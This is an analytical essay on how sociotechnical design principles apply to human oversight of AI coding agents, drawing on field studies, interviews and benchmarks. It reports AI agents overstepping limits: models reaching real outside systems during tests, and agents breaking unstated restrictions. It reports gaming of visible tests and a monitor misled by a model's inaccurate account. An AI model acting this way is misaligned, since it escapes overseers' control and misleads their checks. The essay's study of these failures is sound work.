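When a chat was beyond the agent's ability, workers rescued it, though this took extra time. They did much worse with frustrated customers, who were also 6 percentage points more likely to come back with the same problem. Workers who took over those chats replied more slowly, wrote less and showed less initiative. The algorithm tended to bring them in late, after the frustration had built up, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little hope of recovery. However, this comparison isn't randomized. A chat is in the third row because its customer became frustrated, while many customers in the matching chats were presumably content, so some gap would appear even with perfect supervision.

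Multiplying each group's share by its change in rating gives its contribution to the decline. Chats that the agent finished alone contribute about 0.30 points, frustrated customers 0.08, and unprompted takeovers 0.06, so about two-thirds of the decline comes from chats in which nobody intervened. Those customers returned no more often than others did, so the agent probably solved their problems in a way they disliked. That is a real problem, but it is mostly not a case of supervisors missing wrong results.

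The supervisors' other chats improved slightly, by 0.09 points, and became 1.8 percent shorter. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the time the agent freed up. Pay may also have helped, as Kelly would have suspected, because Alibaba paid a quality bonus on those chats but paid for routine chats by number alone. Both groups were paid this way, so pay alone can't explain the difference between them, but only the supervisors could leave the routine chats to an agent.

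Alibaba tested one agent with one form of supervision, so the experiment can't show whether a different pairing would have done better. Wang and colleagues discuss having some workers only supervise. These specialists might notice a frustrated customer sooner, but they would deal with angry people all day and gradually become less familiar with ordinary service work. The experiment also provides little evidence about overload, since the agent was eligible to handle only about 6 percent of chats.

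### Making advertisements with an agent

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent. The teams used a shared online workspace to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could write and edit text and choose or create images, but only a person could submit an advertisement, so a person always made the final check.

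Human-AI teams produced 50 percent more advertisements per worker than human teams. Independent raters scored their text higher and their images lower. People who worked with an agent made 73 percent fewer direct edits to the text and delegated 17 percent more of the work. They may have edited less because they checked less, or because better text needed less correction. The weaker images may reflect some lack of checking, because people could have replaced them before submitting. But Ju and Aral were studying output and planted no errors, so they couldn't measure how many errors a person would have caught.

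Ju and Aral's most relevant result for joint optimization is that friendly and supportive messages were associated with higher productivity in human teams, but with lower productivity and worse advertisements in human-AI teams. In human-AI teams, messages about the task were associated with better advertisements. Ju and Aral assigned partners at random but not the style of conversation, so better teams may simply have talked differently. If the style did affect the results, the best way of working depends on the partner, and a company would need to know that before it could say that the agent and the job have to be chosen together.

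In a separate trial at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that an AI assistant for customer service workers raised ratings for the weaker performers and lowered them for the best. The assistant did not act by itself, so this is indirect evidence about agents. But the result is still a reason against giving every worker the same combination of technology and job.

### Bainbridge's ironies

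In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described what happens when engineers automate part of a process and leave the rest to a person. She drew her examples mainly from chemical plants and similar industries, with some from aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator gets the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. These may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and designers may have given little thought to how to support them.

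Those tasks consist mainly of watching the system and taking over when it fails. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and a failure usually demands more skill than normal running does. It also requires an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to form this picture, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

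A company automates a decision because the computer makes it better or faster, then asks a person to confirm that the computer is right. But if human judgment wasn't good enough to make the decision, it may not be good enough to check it. Bainbridge calls the resulting job "very boring but very responsible". She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

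She reasons mostly from earlier studies, and not all of her account applies to coding agents. A chemical reaction continues while the operator thinks, but a developer can pause an agent or read its changes the next morning. The half-hour limit therefore matters more for someone who watches an agent's log than for someone who reviews finished code. Her argument about skill applies more directly, because a developer who no longer writes code may slowly lose the ability to judge it, and a beginner who has always used agents may never acquire that ability.

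Bainbridge's remedies include regular manual work, practice on simulators and automatic alarms. She also says that if people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide in a way and at a speed they can follow, "even when this may not be the most efficient method technically". Following that advice amounts to choosing agent A over agent B.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

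*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, claiming that overseeing them weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Users have to pursue a goal, approve actions, follow a long plan and think about safety all at once, at a pace faster than anyone can read. They respond by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. As they examine less of the agent's work, they get less practice and become worse at examining it.

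Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop that Bainbridge did not describe. AI companies often train models on people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and a company treats their approval as a sign of good work, training will favor agents that produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans. These are easier to approve without thought, so oversight gets even worse. The loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and have not measured it.

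Some of their other evidence is also indirect. They cite studies of skill loss and weaker critical thinking among AI users, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That study didn't test people overseeing AI, and lower connectivity during a task doesn't show that a skill has been lost. Their claim covers both declining attention and lasting loss of skill, which need different evidence. Anthropic's testers suggest that attention declines over a single session, though a night's sleep may restore it. Showing a lasting loss of skill would require testing the same developers over months.

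One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests that people do adapt somewhat, but it doesn't show that these users catch the problems that matter.

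Another objection is that better tools, explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that people rarely read explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface lets a tired person rest. They want companies to provide breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. They also want companies to plant errors to see whether overseers catch them, and to stop setting output targets that discourage careful checking. Auto mode strongly supports the objection in one respect, because software caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But a dangerous command is easier to recognize than a wrong decision about, say, which customers should get refunds.

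The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as developers learn to make agents do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require, and that ratings from careless overseers are a bad basis for training better agents. They also argue that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. This argument is the strongest because it would hold even for a highly capable agent, but it supports keeping people involved in decisions about goals more than having them approve individual commands.

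### What joint optimization adds

Most of what joint optimization predicts about agents can be predicted without it. Simple arithmetic shows that a reviewer with 12 half-hour slots will struggle with 36 changes. Bainbridge predicts that people will be inattentive and out of practice when they do only the parts of a process that weren't automated, and Mitchell and colleagues predict that this gets worse with time. Their accounts also explain how the failure comes about, whereas joint optimization implies only that some combination of agent and job is best, not which one.

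It does make one prediction of its own, that the value of improving the overseer's job depends on the agent. In the payoff table, an engaged overseer adds 40 points with agent A but only 30 with agent B. Breaks, training and rotation should therefore help more when people review small, readable changes than when they review huge ones. If better jobs helped equally with every agent, a company could choose the agent and the job separately without losing anything, as long as it judged both by the combined goal. Bainbridge and Mitchell's group both recommend changing machines as well as jobs, but neither argument requires the value of a better job to depend on the machine.

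There is little evidence that designing the agent before the human job makes oversight fail. Ju and Aral's result on conversation is consistent with the claim, although they didn't assign the conversations at random. Another hint comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 percent of permission requests. People who approve nearly every command evidently do engage with plans, so how the agent presents its work may affect how well they oversee it. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a high rejection rate doesn't show that users reject the right plans. Beekun found that factory projects had smaller productivity gains when they changed the technology too, which is a reason not to assume that changing both the technology and the job will be worthwhile.

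Auto mode shows how a company can fix the developer's job and leave the reviewer's as it was. It spares developers most of the prompts they were answering badly. According to Anthropic, business users who adopted it also ship about 25 percent more code changes, although the keenest developers may have adopted it first. At that rate, a colleague who had time to review 12 changes a day would receive 15.

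## Is oversight weakest where errors are caught far from their source?

A reviewer who receives more changes than she can read will miss errors wherever they came from. The principle of controlling variance at its source predicts that even an alert reviewer with plenty of time will have trouble finding errors that arose many steps earlier in someone else's work.

An error caught late may be harder to correct, because other work now depends on it. It may also be harder to notice, because the clues to it are gone. An error can be hard to correct but easy to notice, like a misprint in a finished book. More errors get past the overseer only when they are harder to notice, so studies that measure only how hard errors are to correct can't show that oversight is weaker.

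### Variance analysis for a coding agent

To test the principle, someone first has to establish where errors arise and where people catch them. Trist's procedure for this has nine steps and comes from the experiment at the Hunsfos paper mill, where a group of workers, technicians and supervisors diagnosed the faults of their own department. Its core is roughly this:

1. List the operations, meaning every step that changes the state of the work, whether a person or a machine performs it.
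2. List the variances that can arise in each operation.
3. Mark which variances cause which others.
4. Pick the key variances, those that significantly affect both production and its costs.
5. Record where each key variance arises, who can see it first and who corrects it.

In the other steps, the analysts ask people how they understand their own roles, then look at maintenance, suppliers, users and company policy. They go back over earlier steps when they learn something new.

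In the online shop with the double charges, the operations are setting the agent's limits, writing the request, reading the code and planning, editing and testing, reviewing, and releasing. Five variances could arise:

- **An ambiguous request.** "Fix the double charges" could mean blocking a second payment or refunding it afterwards.
- **A misread convention.** When a card payment times out, the shop's code tries again under the same order number but with a new payment number. The agent assumes that a repeated charge will have the same payment number, so its check for duplicates never catches a retry.
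- **Excessive permissions.** The agent can change the live customer database, although it needs only a copy.
- **Missing tests.** No test covers a payment that times out.
- **A faulty release.** The shop sends out a fix that still charges some customers twice.

The ambiguous request and the misread convention can each cause a faulty release. Both can also lead to missing tests, because an agent that has misunderstood the job will write tests for the wrong job. Missing tests can also contribute to the misreading, since the agent could have learned the convention from an old test if one had covered timeouts. Excessive permissions can do harm without any release, since the agent might alter customer records directly.

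The misread convention and the ambiguous request are clearly key variances. Missing tests are harder to classify, but they belong on the list because they let other errors through. An analyst who looks only for direct effects might leave them out, since they do no harm when the code happens to be right.

| Variance | Where it arises | Who could see it first | Who corrects it in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
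| Ambiguous request | The developer's message | The agent, if it notices two readings | The reviewing colleague, or support staff after complaints |
| Misread convention | The agent's reading of the code | The developer, if the plan mentions payment numbers | The reviewing colleague, if she knows the payment code |
| Excessive permissions | The security team's settings | The agent, when the live database accepts a command | The security team, probably after an accident |
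| Missing tests | Earlier work on payments | The agent or developer, during planning | The reviewing colleague, or nobody |
| Faulty release | The release | Whoever watches the first customers' payments | The same person, by restoring the old version |

The last row is the only one where the person who can see the variance first also corrects it. The principle therefore predicts that the shop will be good at stopping faults introduced by the release, such as a wrong setting on the live server, and bad at stopping the other four. General inattention gives no reason to expect that pattern. But the table counts as a prediction only if someone writes it before the failures happen.

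### Operators who fixed their own machines

The best factory evidence for the principle comes from *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance* (Wall, Corbett and colleagues, 1990), which examined two ways of running computer-controlled assembly machines. Under specialist control, the more common arrangement, operators ran and watched the machines and left problems to engineers or other specialists. Under operator control, operators dealt with most problems themselves.

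Moving control from specialists to operators reduced downtime, the time machines stood idle because of faults. The reduction was greatest for high-variance systems, where operators met more problems. Operators also reported more intrinsic job satisfaction and less pressure at work. This comparison comes much closer to isolating the effect of variance control than the Durham one, where pay and much else also differed.

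Inattention could explain part of the result, since an operator who only watches a machine may get bored and miss the early signs of a fault. But boredom should be worst on machines that rarely fail, so a more interesting job should have helped most there, and Wall and colleagues found larger gains on the machines that failed often. This pattern isn't conclusive, because unreliable machines also have more downtime to lose. If operator control cut every machine's downtime by a fifth, a machine that had been idle for 300 minutes a week would gain 60 minutes, and one idle for 50 minutes would gain only 10.

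Operators could have reduced downtime by restarting machines sooner, because they no longer waited for an engineer, or by preventing faults. Total downtime is the number of stoppages multiplied by their average length, so a fall in the total could come from either. If a machine stops ten times a week for 30 minutes each time, halving either the number of stoppages or their length cuts weekly downtime from 300 minutes to 150.

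In 1991, researchers reanalyzed the downtime data to separate these explanations. Less waiting would have made each stoppage shorter but no less frequent, while operators' skill would have reduced the number of stoppages. The results clearly supported the skill explanation. Operators had learned basic maintenance and fault correction, and they used this and what they already knew to prevent faults.

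Training and responsibility changed together, so it is harder to tell what the responsibility added. A trained operator who still had to call an engineer for every problem might also have prevented some faults. The reanalysis shows that prevention was the main benefit on these machines, but it doesn't show that waiting never matters.

It is easy to give agents the quick repair without the learning. An agent can correct its own error within seconds, but if neither it nor anyone else retains the lesson, the next task may begin with the same mistake. The workflow in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) is designed to avoid this by turning reviewers' findings that prove correct into permanent tests and adding general lessons to a rulebook that the agents share. This is closer to what the machine operators did than instant repair is.

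### When uncertainty is high

Operator control helped most on high-variance systems, which suggests that the principle is more useful in some jobs than in others. Wright and Cordery (1999), in *Production Uncertainty as a Contextual Moderator of Employee Reactions to Job Design*, studied operators at wastewater treatment works. They defined production uncertainty as the extent to which a qualified person meets unexpected problems on the job. The link between job control and employees' satisfaction and motivation varied with this uncertainty.

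In the wastewater study, uncertainty was a moderator, meaning it changed the strength of the relationship between operators' control and how they felt. Because the study concerns feelings, it can't show that control prevented more faults when uncertainty was high. Its findings are still a reason not to give every job the same amount of control.

Later research, published in 2013, produced a questionnaire for measuring uncertainty in any kind of work. Data from three groups of workers supported distinguishing between uncertainty about resources, about the task itself, and about the job's inputs and outputs. Task uncertainty changed the link between job control and intrinsic satisfaction as the theory predicted. The outcome studied was again satisfaction, although the questionnaire could be used just as well to study errors.

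Uncertainty about a coding agent's task would be high when it changes the shop's old payment code and low when it changes the wording on a button. If the factory results carry over, checking the agent's plans early should prevent many more errors in the payment code than in the button wording. A company that checks every plan equally would waste much of its developers' time, and might wrongly conclude from the average across all tasks that early checking does little.

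### Five minutes before the agent starts

Suppose a team gives an agent 100 requests, and 20 are ambiguous enough for the agent to do the wrong thing. A developer can check each request before work starts by asking the agent for its plan and correcting any misunderstanding. Each check takes 5 minutes, and the checks catch 80 percent of the ambiguous requests. Each ambiguous request that gets through takes up 120 minutes of somebody's time later.

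- Without early checks, 20 misses cost 20 × 120 = 2,400 minutes.
- With early checks, the checks take 100 × 5 = 500 minutes. They catch 16 of the ambiguous requests, and the remaining four cost 4 × 120 = 480 minutes, so the total is 980.

The team saves 1,420 minutes, or nearly 24 hours. More generally, let *p* be the share of requests that are ambiguous, *c* the minutes each check takes, *q* the share of ambiguous requests it catches, and *d* the minutes each miss costs. Checking pays when the time it saves per task, *q* × *p* × *d*, is more than *c*, so it pays when

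*p* > *c* / (*q* × *d*).

With these numbers, the threshold is 5 / (0.8 × 120), or about 5 percent. If a smaller share of requests is ambiguous, the developer would do better to let the agent start and accept an occasional wasted task.

The answer depends heavily on how long a miss takes to fix. An agent that can redo a whole task quickly might reduce that time to 30 minutes, as long as someone notices the miss before the release. The threshold then rises to about 21 percent. With 20 ambiguous requests, early checking takes 620 minutes and skipping it takes 600, so checking early no longer saves time. Faster agents therefore weaken the case for early checks, but only on work that is easy to undo.

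A developer can also check only the requests that look doubtful. Suppose 30 of the 100 do, including 18 of the 20 that really are ambiguous. Checking those 30 takes 150 minutes and catches 80 percent of the 18, or 14.4 on average. The other 5.6 ambiguous requests take another 672 minutes, for a total of 822. This takes less time than checking everything, but it depends on the developer recognizing which requests are doubtful. People find this hard with their own writing because they know what they meant.

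All of this concerns the burden of late correction and assumes that someone eventually finds every error. If the final reviewer finds only half, ten wrong fixes reach customers without early checks and two with them. The early checks make the shop safer even though the reviewer finds the same share of errors as before. Only evidence can show whether she finds a smaller share of errors because they arose earlier.

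### What developers do in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversaw coding agents. All used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 worked for Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits and standing instructions in advance, planning with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result.

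Much of what they did fits the principle of variance control at source, though nobody had told them about it. They drafted plans with the agent and divided large tasks into pieces they could test separately. One said it was better to have a design up front than to change the code later. Another sometimes wrote the crucial lines himself when the agent's plan kept missing the point. They had learned that errors in the plan led to more work later.

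Developers found it hard to correct the agent later. Two said that redirecting it mid-task was inefficient and unreliable, and one of them preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. After the agent fixed a fault, developers felt they had to review all the code again in case it had changed something else. One spent a long time working out how to change something as small as a font size because he had not written the code. These accounts support the claim that errors caught far from their source take more work to correct.

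The developers rarely watched the agent work. They talked most about the final review, the step furthest from the request, where they relied on shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and code for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One developer had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that they "looked legit".

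The variance table shows where these shortcuts can fail. Checking a plan catches errors already in the plan, but not one that arises forty steps later. One developer found that an agent would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. Tests catch a misread convention only if their author understood the convention. If an agent's code wrongly treats every repeated charge as having the same payment number, the agent may well write a test with the same error, and the faulty code will pass.

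So these developers did try to control errors early, but some then used the early check as a reason to check less later, which could leave them more exposed to errors that arise in between. Another difficulty for the principle is that being near the source helps only someone who can recognize a variance there. The developer who released the unfamiliar feature reviewed the code soon after the agent wrote it, but he lacked much of the knowledge needed to judge it.

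Interviews can't show how often any of this lets an error through. The developers gave the agents fairly small tasks, which needed less watching, and agents have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. The interviewers also asked what developers did before, during and after a run, so the four kinds of oversight partly reflect the questions. Mitchell and colleagues cite the study to show that experienced developers put efficiency first. The study does support this, but it doesn't show that the developers are wrong to do so.

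Other experienced users shared this concern in a survey in *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjustable oversight. Of 21 users of coding agents, 13 worried about subtle bugs that get past review, 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code, and 11 wanted the agent to check in at important milestones. Milestone check-ins would let the overseer review work closer to where errors start than a final review does, without the constant interruptions that cause approval fatigue. However, the survey measured only users' preferences, so it doesn't show whether these check-ins work.

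### Tests that the agent can see

Two experiments with coding agents give more reason to doubt passing tests. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build other agents from written requirements. Builds that scored 90 or above by the end of development averaged 9.9 on cases that the researchers had held back. Luck doesn't explain a fall of 80 points, although any group chosen for high scores will include some lucky builds and do a little worse next time. *Building to the Test* (2026) similarly concludes that when agents can run the checking program while they work, a passing score doesn't mean they have built what the user asked for.

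An agent that tests its own code as it writes is controlling variances very close to their source. These results show that closeness isn't enough. The check also has to be independent of whatever caused the error, because an agent that can see or change the tests can pass them without doing the job. Test cases held back until the end can be better at finding errors, although a simple reading of the principle would favor the earlier check.

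A company could separate the effects of distance from those of missing information with a fairly small experiment. It would plant the same misread convention in a set of tasks and randomly divide rested reviewers into three groups with equal time:

- One group checks the agent's plan, which mentions the assumption about payment numbers.
- Another checks the finished change alone.
- The last checks the finished change together with the original request and the plan.

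If inattention explains missed errors, all three groups should do about equally well. If the group with only the finished change does much worse, that is a result we would expect from the principle but not from inattention. And if the last group, which also has the request and plan, does as well as the group that checked the plan, then the reviewers who saw only the finished change did worse because they lacked information, which a company could supply without moving the review.

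### An open connection that nobody checked

In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the test environments for all four. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In single runs, the model actively worked for between 10 and 34 hours.

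Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of what the models had done, and disclosed them on July 30. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

A variance table would list the partner's configuration as the source of this fault. The model could detect it first, during the test, and the company that owned the model found it up to seven months later. A simple check at the source would have been to try to reach an outside website from inside the environment before the test began. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

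The case fits the principle well, but it is weak evidence because its four failures were explained only after they happened. Inattention also explains them, since nobody seems to have been following the runs closely enough to stop them.

Anthropic later ran a more useful test, applying several automatic monitors to the incidents it had studied in depth. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the event would have missed one incident, because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated that claim as true.

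The late monitor was software, so human inattention can't explain why it missed the error. It failed because it relied on an inaccurate account from the agent that made the error. A reviewer who reads an agent's confident summary is in much the same position. The later monitors caught the other incidents, so lateness seems to matter less here than relying on the agent's account. However, the two kinds of monitor differed in more than timing, and Anthropic tried them on only a handful of incidents that it already understood.

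### Proofs that a computer checks

Some errors can now be caught without a reviewer's judgment. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Such a proof covers every permitted input, while a test tries only some. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

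The project began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether any crash it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that the team automatically turned these tests into formal specifications, exact statements of what must be true. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof and, in the process, found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed.

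A team could use such proofs to control variances at their source. If the team accepted an agent's change only with a valid proof, the agent would have to remove crashes and memory errors while still working on the code, and colleagues would not have to spot them later. The checker also applies the same rules to every proof, whereas a colleague who has reviewed hundreds of changes may be too tired to notice an error.

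The October project, however, examined libraries that people had written earlier, and some of the bugs it caught had gone undetected for years. A strong check can evidently catch errors far from their source, so distance alone doesn't make oversight weak.

A reviewer can recognize all of these errors without knowing the author's intentions, since a crash, for example, is a fault whatever the program is for. If the shop refunds a payment instead of blocking it, however, that is a fault only if the developer wanted the payment blocked, and the further a reviewer is from the original request, the less she may know about what the developer wanted. The principle's predictions should therefore be much more accurate for errors that depend on intention than for crashes.

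Proofs do little to catch errors of intention. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the no-crash guarantees cover particular entry points, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a model of one kind of chip and operating system. Within those limits, the proofs establish that the programs will not crash, but not that the programs do what their users want.

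Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, points out that someone has to state a property before it can be verified. TLA+ is a language for describing how a system should behave and checking the design. A shop might ask an agent to prove that no order ever has more than one successful payment. The agent could supply a flawless proof, but customers who add an item to an order they have already paid for couldn't pay for the new item, because that would require a second payment.

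Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They write for a verification company, which has an interest in saying that customers still need experts, but the argument is sound. Proofs would strengthen the rows about code in the variance table. The ambiguous request would then account for a larger share of the remaining errors, so checking it early would become relatively more important.

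### Where the principle breaks down

Cherns's principle assumes that the people near a variance can do something about it. With AI agents, the source may be in the training of a model that another company owns. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic investigated why one model had so persistently discounted evidence that its surroundings were real. Even with the training data and the model, it could not identify a single root cause, but it found that more training aimed at good behavior reduced the problem.

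A developer at the shop has even less chance of correcting such a fault where it arises. She can restrict the agent's permissions, which limits the damage but doesn't fix the cause. Cherns asked for control "as close as possible" to the source, and her restrictions arguably meet that standard because they are as close as she can get. But this reading allows a check at almost any distance if nobody could have made an earlier one, so the principle no longer predicts where oversight will fail.

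The agent may also be the first to notice a variance. In the factory, the operator who noticed a fault had a reason to fix it and could stop the machine. In the incidents that Anthropic studied, one model eventually realized that it was dealing with real systems and stopped. But when the company reran the episode from earlier points, the model carried on in most attempts, so the good outcome may have been luck. A second model recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. An early version of another model tried to abandon its task, had no way to do so, and went on to break into outside systems.

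An easy way for an agent to stop and report a problem would have helped only in the last of these. The second model had the right fact but drew the wrong conclusion from it, and a reporting mechanism can't prevent that. Following the principle means relying on the agent for variances that only it sees, which is sensible only if the agent has shown that it acts well on what it notices. The evidence from these incidents isn't encouraging, although the models were running without their usual safeguards and had been asked to attack something as part of the tests.

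Local correction can also hide a fault from everyone else. In the mines, made work at least showed up in what the pit paid for it. If 30 developers each spend ten minutes a week correcting the same misread convention, the company loses five hours a week and nobody sees a pattern, even though each correction follows the principle. A line in the agent's standing instructions might end the problem, but someone has to know that it is common. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues called his file of such instructions his most important asset and said he was constantly improving it.

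The machine operators' employers had a similar problem. When operators fix most faults themselves, the engineers stop hearing about them and may not learn that a certain part keeps failing. The researchers who reanalyzed the downtime data saw a new role for specialists as trainers and advisers, which would keep them talking with the operators. Agents need a more deliberate arrangement because their repairs can leave no trace. If an agent reruns an unreliable test until it happens to pass, the developer sees a pass, and the next agent to work on the code has the same problem. An automatic record of every failed attempt would let someone count how often this happens, even if nobody reads it until the end of the month.

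## How much should be specified in advance for agents and their overseers?

An agent's file of standing instructions tends to grow because someone adds a line after every mistake. The principle of minimal critical specification is a reason to keep such files short. P. G. Herbst, who had worked at the Tavistock Institute, set out the principle in 1974, and Cherns included it in his list two years later.

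Ravn (2019), in *Minimal critical specification and collective organisational redesign*, quotes Herbst's definition of the principle, in which designers look for "the minimal set of conditions" under which a production unit can maintain and adjust itself. In the best design, the unit needs nobody outside it to supervise or coordinate its internal work. According to Mumford, people often take Cherns's shorter version to mean giving a group clear objectives and letting it decide how to meet them.

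The method should be left open mainly because designers can't foresee the conditions of the work. STS Roundtable's *Renewal of the Conceptual Foundation for STS Design (STSD)* explains that Cherns wanted to keep options open for future job-holders and future contingencies. If ten things about a job can each be normal or abnormal, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible situations. A few rules can cover them all if each condition needs its own response. But when conditions interact, as when a bad mine roof changes what a crew should do about a late shift, the rules soon need exceptions, which need further exceptions of their own.

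Workers usually cope by bending the rules. *Working to Rule*, a page by the union Industrial Workers of the World (IWW), describes a protest in which workers obey every rule to the letter, and predicts that production would plummet. The union is recommending the tactic and reports no measurement, but the tactic would be useless if written rules were enough to run a workplace. Still, the consultants in the Indian weaving trial raised productivity partly by introducing standard procedures. This is therefore an argument against fixing responses in advance to conditions that nobody can foresee, though a maintenance schedule may still be sensible.

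### What the field studies can't separate

Specification is how much someone decides in advance, while autonomy is who decides the rest. A supervisor who gives fresh orders every morning specifies little in advance but leaves the workers no autonomy. The men on Durham's No. 2 Panel had plenty of autonomy and used it to set themselves a regular two-week rotation. Studies of autonomous groups generally changed specification and autonomy together, so they can't show whether fewer rules helped. A proper test would compare groups with the same authority but different amounts of prescribed method.

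Ravn's study is a rare attempt to apply the principle deliberately, at a Norwegian yard that builds processing plants for offshore oil and gas. Workers were losing time searching for parts, and the warehouse needed up to 48 hours to fill an order. Researchers and company staff drafted a general plan for moving materials. At a workshop of 25 people, each of the four main departments then worked out the details for its own area.

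Almost a year later, the warehouse was handling orders in two hours on average, and the departments reported smoother work, less stress and more control. The yard had not met its productivity goal, although several participants thought it was too early to judge. The general plan included packing all the parts for a task together and running transport to a timetable, and these changes could have sped up deliveries no matter who settled the details. Nobody tried the same plan with the details dictated from above, and Ravn says one case can't support a general conclusion.

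### Two uses that pull apart

Under this principle, a company tells overseers what they must catch and lets them choose what to inspect and when. A reviewer at the online shop could then spend forty minutes on a change to the refund code and two on the wording of a button. A rule requiring the same 25-item checklist for every change would prevent this. Approval prompts also restrict her, because the software determines what she inspects and when.

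The principle lets an agent choose its own method. Giving a colleague that freedom works partly because colleagues respect many limits that nobody mentions. An agent may not respect them, so the list of essentials is longer for an agent than for a person doing the same job.

Herbst's ideal is a unit without outside supervision. If the agent alone is the unit, this means an agent without an overseer, which assumes that the agent can already regulate itself. It makes more sense to treat the agent and its overseer as one unit and set conditions for both.

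The two uses lead to opposite predictions. Too many rules should produce routine approval, because each rule generates requests for permission or exceptions. Too few should let an agent reach its goal by unacceptable means. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the overseer has an hour for prompts:

- If only deletions and payments need approval, she might get 20 prompts that include eight of the harmful actions. With three minutes for each prompt, she catches 90 percent of those eight, or about seven.
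- If everything needs approval, all ten harmful actions reach her, but she has 12 seconds for each prompt. If she catches 20 percent, she stops two.
- If nothing needs approval, she stops none.

The catch rates are invented, but any steep enough fall in attention gives the same pattern. An analyst could fit one or the other prediction to almost any accident, so the analyst needs to specify what the records would show under each. If there were too many rules, the records should show that the overseer received the harmful request and approved it. If there were too few, they should show that the agent finished its task but broke a limit that its instructions didn't clearly state. Another possible explanation for the second kind of failure is that vague instructions confuse agents, but then agents should also finish fewer tasks.

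Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts, which fits the first prediction. However, that experiment compared early prompts with late ones rather than strict rules with loose ones. The evidence on the second prediction is more direct.

### What agents do when instructions are incomplete

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, gave 48 computer tasks to five models, each running in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with tools and context). Each task had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the limits were ambiguous or missing. The researchers judged every run against the complete version, including limits that the agent had never seen. Across 20,160 runs, the results were:

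| Gap in the instructions | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the limits were missing, agents finished as many tasks as before but broke the limits in nearly all of them, which confusion can't explain. This kind of failure is also hard for an overseer to notice, because the finished work may look fine.

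The 4.7 percent figure is little help in estimating how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately supplied tools that led to forbidden data. A new employee might also open a file that nobody had marked as private. The researchers didn't test people, so the study isn't evidence that a colleague would have done better. The result for ambiguous limits is more informative, because the agents had some warning and could have asked.

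The agents seldom asked for clarification. Their requests got no reply in this study, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing each run in which an agent asked with the average result of the same agent under complete instructions. Success would have risen by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the limits were missing. This is probably because an agent without a goal soon gets stuck, while an agent without a limit can keep working.

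*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, sorts responses to vague requests into asking a question, stating an assumption and carrying on, and showing no sign of noticing the vagueness. If the work is easy to undo, a stated assumption may serve the overseer almost as well as a question, since she can correct it when she sees the result. If the agent shows no sign of noticing, she has no stated assumption to correct. *LHAW* (2026), which removed information from long tasks, reports that some agents cut corners or removed restrictions, but not how often.

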